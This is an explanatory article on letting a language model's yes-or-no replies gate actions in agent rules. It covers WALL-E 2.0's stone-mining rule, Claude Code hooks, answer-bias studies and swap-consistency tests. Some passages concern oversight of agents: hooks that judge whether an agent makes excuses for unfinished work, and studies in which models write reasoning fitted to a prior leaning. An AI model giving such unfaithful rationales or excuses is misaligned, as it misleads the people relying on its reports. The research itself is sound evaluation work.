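# Using a language model's yes-or-no answers to judge tools inside an agent's rules

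## A yes-or-no question inside an agent's rule

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it, which lets it answer questions and write code. An AI agent uses such a model over many steps. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. A tool is anything the agent can choose to use, such as a pickaxe in a game inventory or a software function that deletes a file.

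Models choose bad actions fairly often, so developers add rules, which are pieces of ordinary code that inspect the situation and the proposed action, then allow or block the action. Most rules don't need a model. For example, code can look up whether a crafting table is nearby. Other conditions are easy for a person to apply but awkward to program. To check a condition such as "the agent needs a wood pickaxe or something better", the code has to define what counts as better. The rule can instead send a language model a yes-or-no question and act on the answer. The gate is the point in the rule where that answer decides whether the action goes ahead.

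This keeps the code short, but it means that a check on a model's judgement relies on a model's judgement. Whether that is a reasonable trade-off depends on how often the answer is wrong, whether the errors are mostly a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no", and how much harm they do.

### The rule for mining stone

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, published an example small enough to read in full. WALL-E 2.0 is an agent that learns rules from its own play and turns them into functions in the programming language Python. (The version that Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published at the NeurIPS conference drops the number from the title, which makes it easy to confuse with a 2024 predecessor.)

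One of its test environments is Mars, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. According to *Mars* (2024), the game builds on Crafter, an older game in which a player on a 64-by-64 grid sees only a small patch at a time and tries to unlock achievements while staying alive. Mars can change the terrain, the conditions of survival and the dependencies between tasks so that common sense misleads the player. For example, trees may drop iron, and a table may require diamonds.

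After some play, a language model receives the record of actions and outcomes and writes rules in English, each naming a condition under which an action will fail. One of them holds that mining stone fails unless the inventory contains a wood pickaxe or better. A further prompt has the model translate the rule into Python. The result is a function with the name `Rule_4_mine`, which in simplified form works like this:

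```
if action is "mine" and block is "stone":
    better_tool = no
    for each item in the inventory other than wood_pickaxe:
        reply = LLM_request("is {item} better than wood_pickaxe?" ...)
        if reply is exactly "True":
            better_tool = yes, and leave the loop
    if wood_pickaxe is in the inventory, or better_tool is yes:
        report success
    otherwise:
        report failure and suggest getting a suitable tool
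for any other action:
    report success
```

The first line limits the rule to one action on one material, and the rule lets everything else through unchanged. The loop then goes through the inventory item by item. `LLM_request` sends text to a language model and returns the reply. The text consists of the question and an instruction to reply only True or False. It doesn't mention stone, mining or Mars.

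The paper includes a sample inventory of two saplings, two wood pickaxes and a wood sword. With that inventory, the function sends the model up to two questions: whether a sapling is better than a wood pickaxe, and whether a wood sword is. The replies can't change the result, because the agent already has a wood pickaxe and the last test passes regardless. They matter only when the agent has no wood pickaxe, in which case a single "True" about any item is enough to pass the check.

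This rule could have used a fixed list instead of consulting a model, as the neighbouring rule for mining iron does for acceptable pickaxes. Of the nine Mars rules that the paper prints as code, only this one and `Rule_7_make` call `LLM_request`. `Rule_7_make` sends an open question about which materials a tool requires, although the game's designers may have changed the recipe.

### How a reply acquires the authority of code

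The rule is part of a loop that engineers call model-predictive control, in which an agent tests an action on a predictive model of the world before taking it. In WALL-E 2.0, the predictive model is a language model. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and this "world model" predicts whether the action will succeed or fail. Zhou and colleagues limit the prediction to success or failure because the rest of the outcome mostly follows from it. For example, if the agent succeeds in making a table, it has one more table and fewer materials.

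Next the program applies the rules, which override the prediction wherever the two conflict. If the outcome is failure, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, and proposes something else. The cycle repeats until a proposal passes or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. In the published pseudocode, the last proposal goes to the game at that limit even if the rules have rejected it.

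Giving rules priority makes sense when they compute their answer from recorded facts. A language model may predict that the agent can craft a sword in an empty field, and a line of code that finds no table nearby should overrule it. Zhou and colleagues also argue that rules in code constrain the model more strictly than rules in a prompt, which a model may not follow. That argument applies only partly to `Rule_4_mine`. The code strictly determines what happens after the reply arrives, but the reply comes from a language model and can reflect that model's mistakes about tools. If the world model predicts that mining will succeed and the replies inside the rule lead to "failure", one model output overrides another because it passed through a Python function.

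The second output may be preferable because a narrow question about two tools may be easier than a broad prediction about an action in a complicated state. This seems plausible, but WALL-E 2.0 does not test it.

A "no" at the gate also has more force than a "yes". *WALL-E* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, explains in an appendix that a rule for detecting failures is active only when it returns failure. A "no" therefore overrides a prediction of success, while a "yes" leaves the world model's prediction in place, even if that prediction is failure. A wrong "yes" sends the agent off to mine only if the world model also wrongly predicts success. The protection depends on how often the two are wrong together, and it may be weak if both outputs come from the same model and reflect the same errors about swords and pickaxes.

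### Where the question came from

The 2024 version of WALL-E played Minecraft, and its prompts show how calls to a language model ended up in its rules. The prompt for learning rules required general ones that named no specific item or tool. This encourages rules such as "mining fails if the tool does not suit the material", which is general because it leaves out which tools suit which materials. To supply such facts, the prompt for writing code told the model to add a call to `LLM_request` wherever a rule needed the model's own knowledge to judge an item or an action. The call would send the question to GPT-4, at the time a leading model from OpenAI. The prompt included an example question, whether some item can be destroyed, with the instruction to reply only True or False.

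The resulting mining rule contains the question "Is the tool '{tool}' appropriate for mining '{obj}' in Minecraft?" This question includes the game and the purpose, unlike the later question about wood pickaxes. The rule blocks the action only when the reply is exactly "False", so a garbled reply would let the action through in 2024, whereas it would count as a no in 2025.

Relying on a model's memory was reasonable in Minecraft because people have written so much about the game. It is riskier in Mars, whose designers set out to make such memory unreliable. The code-writing prompt in the 2025 paper no longer explains `LLM_request`, yet the function still appears in the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), a follow-up that shares authors with WALL-E, instead stresses that its rules run locally, with no further call to a language model.

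Neither WALL-E paper measures how often the replies are right. The closest figure is the cover rate, the share of the world model's wrong predictions that the learned rules correct. It reached 92.3% in Mars, and Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported 96% for mining actions in Minecraft. These rates are encouraging because they would be hard to reach if the rules depended on replies that were mostly noise. But the cover rate is calculated for a whole set of rules. Of the two mining rules in Minecraft, one sends a model the question about the tool and the other looks for the tool in the inventory, and the cover rate doesn't show which rule made the corrections. It also covers only predictions the world model got wrong, so it would not fall if a bad reply spoiled a correct prediction.

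### The same gate in coding agents

The pattern also appears outside games. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users attach hooks, which are checks that run at fixed moments in a session. Most hooks are ordinary scripts, but Anthropic also offers a prompt-based hook for what its guide calls "decisions that require judgment rather than deterministic rules". This division of labour is close to the one in the 2024 WALL-E prompt. The user writes a condition in plain English. Just before the agent uses a tool, Claude Code sends that condition and the details of the proposed call to a Claude model, which returns a small record whose `ok` field is true or false. If it is false, Claude Code blocks the call.

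By default, a refusal ends the agent's turn. If the user changes one setting, the agent instead receives the reason for the refusal and can try something else, much as the mining agent does after a failed check. One example condition in Anthropic's reference manual blocks any shell command that reads `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords. The model that Claude Code uses for background work answers the yes-or-no question by default, but the user can choose a more capable one.

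Captain Hook, a library for writing such checks, has a function called `llm_gate`. In one example from its guide, *LLM Hooks*, the model judges whether the agent is making excuses for not completing its task. If the model's verdict has `block` set to true, the agent cannot proceed. The guide says each call adds a delay of 2 to 10 seconds, and it recommends running fast text matching first and calling the model only when something looks suspicious.

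The danger of a wrong yes depends on what the rule does with the answer. In Captain Hook, `llm_gate` blocks the agent on a yes, so a wrong yes stops an honest agent. The mining rule lets the agent proceed on a yes, so a wrong yes can send it to hit a rock without a suitable tool.

### False yes and false no

Checking whether an answer is wrong requires the ground truth, which is the right answer established without the model being tested. In a game, this might come from the source code or from trying the action. A false yes is a yes when the right answer is no, and a false no is the reverse.

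Suppose an agent has two saplings and a wood sword but no pickaxe. The function sends the model its question about the sword, and the model answers "True", which is a false yes. The rule then returns success. If the world model also predicts success, the agent tries to mine the stone and fails. It loses a step and does not receive the suggestion it needed, which was to make a pickaxe. But the game exposes the mistake immediately, and the failed attempt enters the record from which the agent learns.

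A false no, by contrast, can send the agent to make a tool it doesn't need. Suppose the agent has a stone pickaxe but no wood pickaxe, and the stone pickaxe would work. If the model answers "False" for the stone pickaxe, the rule returns failure and the agent goes to gather wood for a wood pickaxe. The game doesn't correct this mistake, because the agent never tries the action that would have worked.

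In the unmodified game, this second situation should almost never arise. Mining stone takes a wood pickaxe, making a stone pickaxe takes stone, and tools do not wear out. An agent with the better tool therefore normally still has the lesser one, and the rule passes regardless of the model's reply. Before the agent makes its first wood pickaxe, it carries nothing better, so the right answer is always no. In ordinary play, then, the model can add only a false yes to a plain check for a wood pickaxe. The question can be useful only in worlds with altered recipes, where a model's general knowledge is least reliable.

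WALL-E discards rules that misjudge recorded outcomes, but this probably catches few of the language model's wrong replies. The test skips any case in which the rule is inactive, and a failure-detecting rule is inactive whenever it reports success, so a false yes never counts against it. A false no counts only if the record contains a case where the agent went ahead and succeeded. Such cases can come from play before the rule existed, but once the rule is in force, it keeps most new ones out of the record.

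### Judging a tool, a plan, or one's own chances

The question in `Rule_4_mine` is about two objects. Once "better" is defined and the game version is specified, the right answer doesn't depend on which agent is playing or what that agent intends to do next, so a tester can establish it once and reuse it.

Judging one's own plan is a different task. A plan such as "gather wood, place a table, make a pickaxe, mine the stone" works from the current position only if every step works in that order, so a single missing material makes it fail. The judge may also be the model that wrote the plan. The world model's prediction about a single proposed action is a small case of this task. The Claude Code hook that runs when the agent is about to stop is roughly another, except that it has a model judge whether all the requested work is complete, which concerns past work instead of future steps.

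To predict its own success, an agent has to account for its competence and luck as well as its plan. A sound plan can fail because the agent carries it out badly or dies on the way. In one variant of Mars the cows shoot arrows, and Zhou and colleagues found that results varied widely with how many cows started near the agent, which no inspection of the plan would reveal. Checking such a prediction requires a success rate over many attempts, whereas the answer to the pickaxe question can be looked up. A model could rank every pickaxe correctly and still approve bad plans or overrate its chances, so its error rate on one of these tasks is not a reliable guide to its error rate on the others.

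## Stating the question and reading the reply

The prompt in `Rule_4_mine` doesn't define "better", so a tester can't look up the correct answer to the pickaxe question. A wood sword is better than a wood pickaxe for fighting a zombie but worse for mining stone, and the prompt mentions neither purpose. If the model assumes the purpose is fighting and replies "True", the rule accepts a sword as a mining tool, even though the reply is a fair answer to the question as written.

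A purpose as broad as "mining" doesn't always settle the question either. Minecraft's golden pickaxe is very fast but very fragile. It has 33 uses, against 132 for a stone pickaxe, according to the Minecraft Wiki's pickaxe page on Fandom. *Golden Pickaxe*, a page from a copy of the wiki, lists it as the fastest pickaxe but puts its mining level at 0, the same as a wooden one. According to MCreator's *Minecraft Harvest Level*, a reference page for people who modify the game, a player can collect a block's contents only if the block's level is no higher than the tool's.

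| | Wooden | Stone | Golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed multiplier | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Seconds to break a stone block | 1.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Uses | 60 | 132 | 33 |
| Harvest level | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Collects iron ore (level 1) | no | yes | no |

Two models could get every figure in the table right and still give opposite answers to "is a golden pickaxe better than a stone pickaxe?", because the answer depends on the task. The golden pickaxe is better for a player who needs thirty blocks of stone in a hurry, since it clears them in 6 seconds instead of 18. A player who needs a hundred blocks is better off with the stone one, because the golden one wears out a third of the way through. The golden pickaxe is useless for mining iron ore, because the ore breaks and leaves nothing to collect.

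### Rewriting the mining question

The obvious repair to the question in `Rule_4_mine` is to add the purpose:

> Is {tool} better than a wood pickaxe for mining stone?

This takes care of the sword but fails on ties, because "better" excludes "equally good". A golden pickaxe has the same harvest level as a wooden one, so a careful model could answer no about a tool that mines stone perfectly well. "At least as good as" covers that case:

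> Is {tool} at least as good as a wood pickaxe for mining stone?

Some pairs still have no answer. On stone, the golden pickaxe is almost six times as fast as the wooden one and lasts about half as long, so neither is at least as good as the other in every respect. A programmer could decide that speed matters more than durability. But the gate doesn't need a ranking. It only has to establish whether one action will succeed, so the comparison can go:

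> Can a player mine stone with {tool}?

Now "mine" is too loose. A Minecraft player can break stone with bare hands in 7.5 seconds and gets nothing for it, so a literal yes would be defensible even for a sapling. The question should name the result that counts as success, and it should rule out help from other tools:

> A player carries {tool} and no other tool. If the player breaks a stone block, will the player receive stone?

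In ordinary Minecraft, this has one right answer. In Mars, the prompt also has to state what the particular world requires. Zhou and colleagues already have WALL-E 2.0 collect such facts in a "knowledge graph", a set of links such as "a table consumes wood", which a model extracts from past attempts. A prompt could draw on that record:

> In this world, collecting stone requires: {requirements from the record}. A player carries {tool} and no other tool. If the player breaks a stone block, will the player receive stone? Reply yes, no or unknown.

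The model can answer "unknown" when the record doesn't yet cover stone. Without that option, it has to answer yes or no from what it learned about Minecraft in training.

When the prompt states the requirement, ordinary code could often do the comparison, and the model is useful mainly where names and descriptions don't match exactly. Stating the requirement also seems to make the model's job much easier. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models can tell when an agent should act and when it should check with the user. Where a written policy determined the answer, three models scored between 97.3% and 100%, and rewording the facts of the case made little difference. On the benchmark's main scenarios, which have no such policy, the same models agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 60% to 73% of the time. The two sets of cases differ in more than the policy,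 and the annotators often disagreed among themselves, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much a policy helps. Still, it would be odd to leave the rule out of the prompt when the programmer knows it.

### Choosing a form for the question

A yes-or-no reply is easy for code to read, but the model may favour one of the two words regardless of what the question means.

The prompt can instead offer a choice between A, the sword, and B, the wood pickaxe. This removes "yes" and "no", but the model can favor a particular letter or position. It also has to choose one of the tools, even if neither is suitable. If the options for mining stone are a sapling and a sword, the right answer is "neither", so the prompt has to allow it.

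The model could also score each tool separately, say from 0 to 10 for mining stone, and code could compare the scores. This makes ties visible, and five tools need only five scores instead of ten pairwise comparisons. But someone has to choose the score at which the gate opens, and a 4 for the sword has no meaning in a game where a tool either yields stone or doesn't.

The model can also supply a fact, such as which blocks a player can collect with a given tool, and code can then make the judgement. The programmer can then see the purpose in the code, and the rules for stone, coal and iron can all use one stored reply. Both versions of WALL-E have similar rules. In `Rule_3_craft`, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, the model names the platform an item requires, such as a furnace, and the code compares it with the platform in the agent's plan. `Rule_7_make`, from 2025, gets a list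 of materials and compares the quantities with the inventory.

A fact is easier to check against a wiki than a verdict of "better", but it gives the code more to parse. `Rule_7_make` treats the reply as a Python dictionary, so an ordinary sentence would crash it unless `LLM_request` converts the text first. In `Rule_3_craft`, the reply "None" means an item needs no platform. "None." with a full stop would block the agent from crafting that item, because the code would treat "none." as the name of a platform.

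### How much the form changes the verdict

Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in five forms: a menu of four responses, the same menu in balanced order, a concise version, a policy-style version, and an open-ended question. Depending on the form, the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by anywhere from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The policy style caused the largest shift for eight of the ten models. Models that gave consistent answers when asked the same question again also tended to hold steady across the forms, so a developer can get an early warning of sensitivity to form by sending one question several times.

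Other studies look at the words "yes" and "no". Survey researchers use the term acquiescence bias for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models, including GPT-4o, using questions about legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts used the first label in a yes-or-no question, asking whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

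In English, the models agreed less often. With the plain yes-or-no question, answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, they rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

In Braun's counts, the models accepted the first label less often when asked a yes-or-no question than in the neutral prompt, whether accepting it took a "yes" or a "no". In the "disagree" question, "no" means that the first label is right. GPT-4o picked that label 2,129 times in the neutral prompt but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, and the other four models show a similar drop. Braun instead concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means. He reports a rise in "no" answers for four of the five models because he compares them with the neutral count for the second label, which has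 the opposite meaning. If the drop carries over to tools, a question such as "is this tool better?" would produce extra false "no" answers, and rewording it so that "no" lets the agent proceed would not prevent these wrong rejections.

More recently, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models are strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. It also cites earlier work on calibration, which estimates a model's default answer from a prompt without content and then corrects for it. Since the direction of the bias varies between models, a developer would have to repeat that estimate for each new one.

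Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took the bias apart in 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions concerned moral dilemmas, but the method is easy to transfer to tools. Suppose the prompt is "Can this tool mine stone?" in half the trials and "Is this tool unable to mine stone?" in the other half. Let *p₊* be the probability of a verdict that the tool works when "yes" expresses it, and *p₋* the probability of the same verdict when "no" expresses it. The bias is

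*b* = *p₊* − *p₋*

For a model that treats the two questions as opposites, *b* is zero. A model that always answers "no" has a *b* of −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, came close to that extreme. Its bias was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", and about −0.49 when the order was reversed. Half the sum of the two figures, −0.70, measures the pull of the word "no", because that pull is the same in both orders. Half the difference, −0.21, measures a pull towards whichever option comes last. (Huang flags these figures because fewer of this model's replies than planned were readable.)

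A near-zero result on this test does not rule out a bias towards one verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied their meaning and order, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. Developers therefore need to test the exact form they plan to use.

Reasoning before answering helped some models a good deal. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's pull towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. At low effort settings, several models often skipped the reasoning.

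Huang also found that the bias is largest where a model is close to undecided. He fits the answers with a curve,

*p±* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's leaning on the question, from −1 to 1, *m* is the shift caused by the wording, and *s* is how gradually the answers change from one verdict to the other. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2 and the model has no leaning (θ = 0), one wording produces a given verdict 73% of the time and the other produces it 27% of the time, a gap of 46 points. With a strong leaning (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%.

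This is another reason to name the purpose. A model asked "Is a sword better than a pickaxe?" may be near the middle of the curve, where incidental wording can decide the answer. Most models should be far from the middle when asked "Will the player receive stone?" None of these studies tested this on tools, but it follows if the curve holds for factual questions as it does for moral ones.

### Poor scoring as part of the problem

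Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have overstated how sensitive models are to phrasing, because their scoring methods miss correct answers in unexpected formats. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates. Under a common automatic method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second model judged whether the written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

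This is a strong objection to older reports of wild swings, but it is less reassuring for a gate. A benchmark score is an average, so it can stay level while individual answers change in both directions. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of answers. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, at least one of the twelve templates changed whether the answer was right. An agent acts on individual answers, so these changes matter even if they cancel out in the average.

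An agent's rule usually has no second model to interpret an oddly formatted reply. If the code accepts only the exact string "True", a correct answer in the wrong format leads to a wrong action. More careful matching code can help without adding another model. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that such code gave results about as stable as a model judge did.

### Turning the reply into a decision

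WALL-E's 2024 mining rule looks only for "False" and the 2025 rule only for "True", so the same reply can have opposite effects.

| Reply | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| True | allows the action | accepts the tool |
| True. | allows the action | rejects the tool |
| Yes | allows the action | rejects the tool |
| False | blocks the action | rejects the tool |
| False. | allows the action | rejects the tool |
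| empty reply | allows the action | rejects the tool |

A full stop after the answer is enough to turn a no into permission in 2024, or a yes into a refusal in 2025. In Braun's study, 99.4% of about 153,000 yes-or-no replies consisted of the single word, "sometimes followed by a dot". A human reader would accept the replies that end in a full stop, but these rules can misread them.

The code that reads the reply can remove spaces and punctuation, ignore capitals and accept "yes" for "true". It shouldn't search for "true" anywhere in the text, because "it is not true that a sword mines stone" would count as true. Any reply that is still unclear belongs in a third category, unreadable, and the programmer should decide in advance what happens then. Allowing the action may be fine for a swing at a rock, where a mistake wastes one step, but blocking is the better default for a command that deletes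 files.

Some replies are unusable for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. In Pochampally's main study, a preview version of Qwen 3.6 produced 53 invalid replies out of 780. In the open-ended format, technical errors in generating structured output made another 130 of its replies unusable. A gate that runs thousands of times will eventually fail to get a usable answer.

Constrained output prevents most formatting failures. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The program running the model can exclude tokens that would break the required format and choose from the rest. If the format permits only "True" and "False", the reply will be one of them.

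Restricting the model to "True" or "False" guarantees a reply the code can read, but not a correct one. It can also hide doubt. A model that would have written "that depends on the version of the game" now has to pick one of the two, and the code can't distinguish that answer from a confident one. Allowing "unknown" as a reply helps, as does letting the model reason before it answers.

Huang tried the opposite approach and let the models state their decisions in free text, which a separate model then classified. Of about 23,000 replies, 97.5% gave a clear decision. Two classifiers from different companies never assigned opposite verdicts to a reply that both classified as clear. This method requires a second model call for each question, which is a lot for a mining rule but may be acceptable before an agent does something irreversible.

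Another way to recover the doubt is to read the model's probabilities. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.51 and "False" 0.49, the written answer is the same as it would be at 0.99 and 0.01. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed that written answers can also misrepresent what a model has learned. In one of their examples, a researcher can either measure whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word should come next. Across six models of that period, measuring the probabilities usually worked as well as asking, or better.

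This seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding that scoring by probability was unreliable, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and Levy's direct method uses the probability of the phrase itself, without asking a question. The probability of "True" after a question about pickaxes is still an answer to a prompt, so any flaw in the prompt affects it. It can also be misleading if the model was about to write something else, such as "The" at the start of an explanation, because the program is then comparing two very unlikely replies. A direct measurement for tools might compare "stone" and "wooden" as the next word after "to mine iron, the player needs a pickaxe made of". That would show what people usually write about Minecraft, which is little help in a world with altered rules. Companies also don't always expose the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew part of this access for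 one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

If a program sends all the questions from `Rule_4_mine` in one conversation, the input for the sword question includes the model's earlier answer about the sapling, which can affect its answer about the sword.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open-weight models. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He then inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, kept the rest of the conversation the same, and measured the change in its answer to another. In 21 of the models, the inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, a very small model,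 the change was 71 points.

An earlier "yes" made a "yes" to the next question more likely in 12% to 100% of the question pairs, depending on the model. In one version of Qwen3, that share rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong replaced a prompt about answering a survey with one about being a helpful assistant. A developer therefore can't correct for carry-over by assuming that each answer makes the same answer to the next question more likely.

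Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them, and he tested no closed frontier models, so the figures may not transfer to a particular agent. Even so, a simple precaution is to send each question in a new conversation that contains the relevant facts and no earlier verdicts. Braun and Huang both kept their requests separate in this way. Putting the whole inventory into one prompt takes fewer calls, but the model then judges the fifth item with its first four verdicts already in its context.

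## Checking the answers against each other

A tester can find some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answers by checking whether its answers contradict each other. If the model's answer is "yes" both to "Is a stone pickaxe better than a wooden one?" and to "Is a wooden pickaxe better than a stone one?", at least one answer is wrong. This check is useful in a game with altered rules, where there may be no wiki to consult.

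### Swapping the two tools

In the swap test, the model answers "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" in separate conversations. If one of the two is better, the right answers are one yes and one no. A model that gives the same answer to both questions is therefore right once and wrong once, and its error is a false yes if it answered yes or a false no if it answered no.

This gives a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose a tester tries *n* pairs of tools, and the model gives the same answer twice for *k* of them. Each of those *k* pairs contains exactly one wrong answer. Every other pair contains either no wrong answers or two. If *w* pairs are wrong twice, then

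wrong answers = *k* + 2*w* ≥ *k*

and the error rate over all 2*n* answers is at least *k*/2*n*. If 14 pairs in 100 come back yes-yes or no-no, at least 14 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 7%.

The tester can also find a minimum rate for each kind of error. Each pair has one question whose right answer is yes and one whose right answer is no, so 100 pairs contain 100 of each. If 4 pairs are answered yes-yes and 10 are answered no-no, the model wrongly answered yes to at least 4% of the questions whose right answer is no, and wrongly answered no to at least 10% of those whose right answer is yes.

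The swap test puts no useful upper bound on the number of wrong answers. Both answers could be wrong in each of the other 86 pairs, which would make 186 wrong answers out of 200. A model that ranks the tools in exactly the reverse order gets every question wrong and still passes the test perfectly. A good result is therefore only weak evidence in a judge's favour, although a bad one is strong evidence against it.

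The bound also fails for ties. If two tools are equally good, "no" is the right answer to both questions. If 6 of the 10 no-no pairs above were ties, the guaranteed number of wrong answers would drop from 14 to 8. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered ties in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, where they had GPT-5.4 mini judge which of two texts expressed more certainty. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A follow-up analysis indicated that most of these pairs were best described as ties. For the bound to hold, a tester should choose a question that rules out ties, such as which tool breaks stone faster, or remove tied pairs before counting.

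Consistency tends to go with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) reworded a comparison prompt ten times and found that wordings that gave more consistent answers when the compared items were swapped generally agreed more often with human judgements. Their models are now old, but the finding suggests a way to choose between two phrasings before collecting correct answers.

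### When the reasoning contradicts itself

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. They told each model to reason step by step before answering, so they could also see the reasoning it gave for contradictory answers.

The questions were deliberately hard. They covered fairly obscure people, places, books and films. They used only facts for which a web search found at least two sources. The two values in each comparison differed by 5% to 25% of the property's full range.

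Ambiguous questions would have made the test unreliable, because a model can give the same answer to a question and its reverse without contradicting itself if the two are interpreted differently. ChatGPT-4o therefore screened every question twice, first alone and then beside its reverse to check that answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction. The researchers inspected samples over five rounds and tightened the filter each time. This reduced the measured contradiction rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, which means that much of the apparent inconsistency in earlier versions came from the questions.

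To check the filter, one of the researchers labelled 800 questions without seeing its verdicts. Among newly generated questions, the filter caught 80% of those the researcher found ambiguous, though most of the questions it removed were clear. About 2% of the surviving pairs still looked ambiguous.

Each model answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as "unfaithful" only if it met three conditions:

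- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

The criterion leaves out occasional mistakes and pairs that a model gets wrong in both directions, so the rates below are not error rates. They cover 15 frontier models, counting three settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately, and one model without instruction training as a baseline.

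| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (baseline) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% |
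| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Many of the low contradiction rates are below 2%, the share of pairs that may still be ambiguous, so some of the contradictions may not be real. The best result is also partly due to the model not always giving a clear answer. With 1,024 tokens for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear yes or no at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes made up reasons for an answer instead. Explicitly allowing "N/A" as a reply reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's contradiction rate to 4.76% but barely helped GPT-4o mini.

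Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards yes or no on a given type of question and then write reasoning to fit. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 tries. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200, often arguing that "south of" means nothing for places on different continents. In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated an obscure Tamil film before or after a 1999 film, whichever supported a yes.

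They also fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting something from a model's internal activations, to Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it had written any reasoning. On types of question left out of the fitting, the best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model would answer yes. This suggests that the model already leans toward an answer before it reasons, though it doesn't prove that this leaning causes the answer.

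A more innocent explanation is that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those different facts. This can't explain the pairs in which the model cited the same facts but changed its argument, which made up 18% of unfaithful pairs in the median model. But in 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues consider it suspicious that a model would give the correct value when asked one way and a false one when asked the other. I don't think this does much to rule out differences in recall, which would produce the same pattern, because their criterion selects pairs that a model gets mostly right one way and mostly wrong the other.

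Other studies give the fitted-reasoning account some support. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) experimented mainly on Mistral-7B, a small model, and found that the more confident it was in its immediate answer, the more often its written reasoning supported that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further by steering the early answer as well as decoding it, but mostly covers cases where the early answer was right. Both explanations are probably true of some pairs. Either way, a developer shouldn't treat a well-argued reply as evidence that the model would answer the reversed question compatibly.

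The newest models in the paired test date from 2025. The closest evidence on 2026 models is Huang's study of moral dilemmas, in which all 23 model configurations showed at least one measurable bias. No one has yet tested whether such biases produce contradictions about facts as simple as pickaxe speeds.

### Replacing "better" with "worse"

If A and B are not tied, "Is B better than A?" and "Is A worse than B?" should both get the opposite answer to "Is A better than B?", and "Is B worse than A?" should get the same answer. The first question (the swap) reverses the names and the second (the negation) changes "better" to "worse", so they expose different faults.

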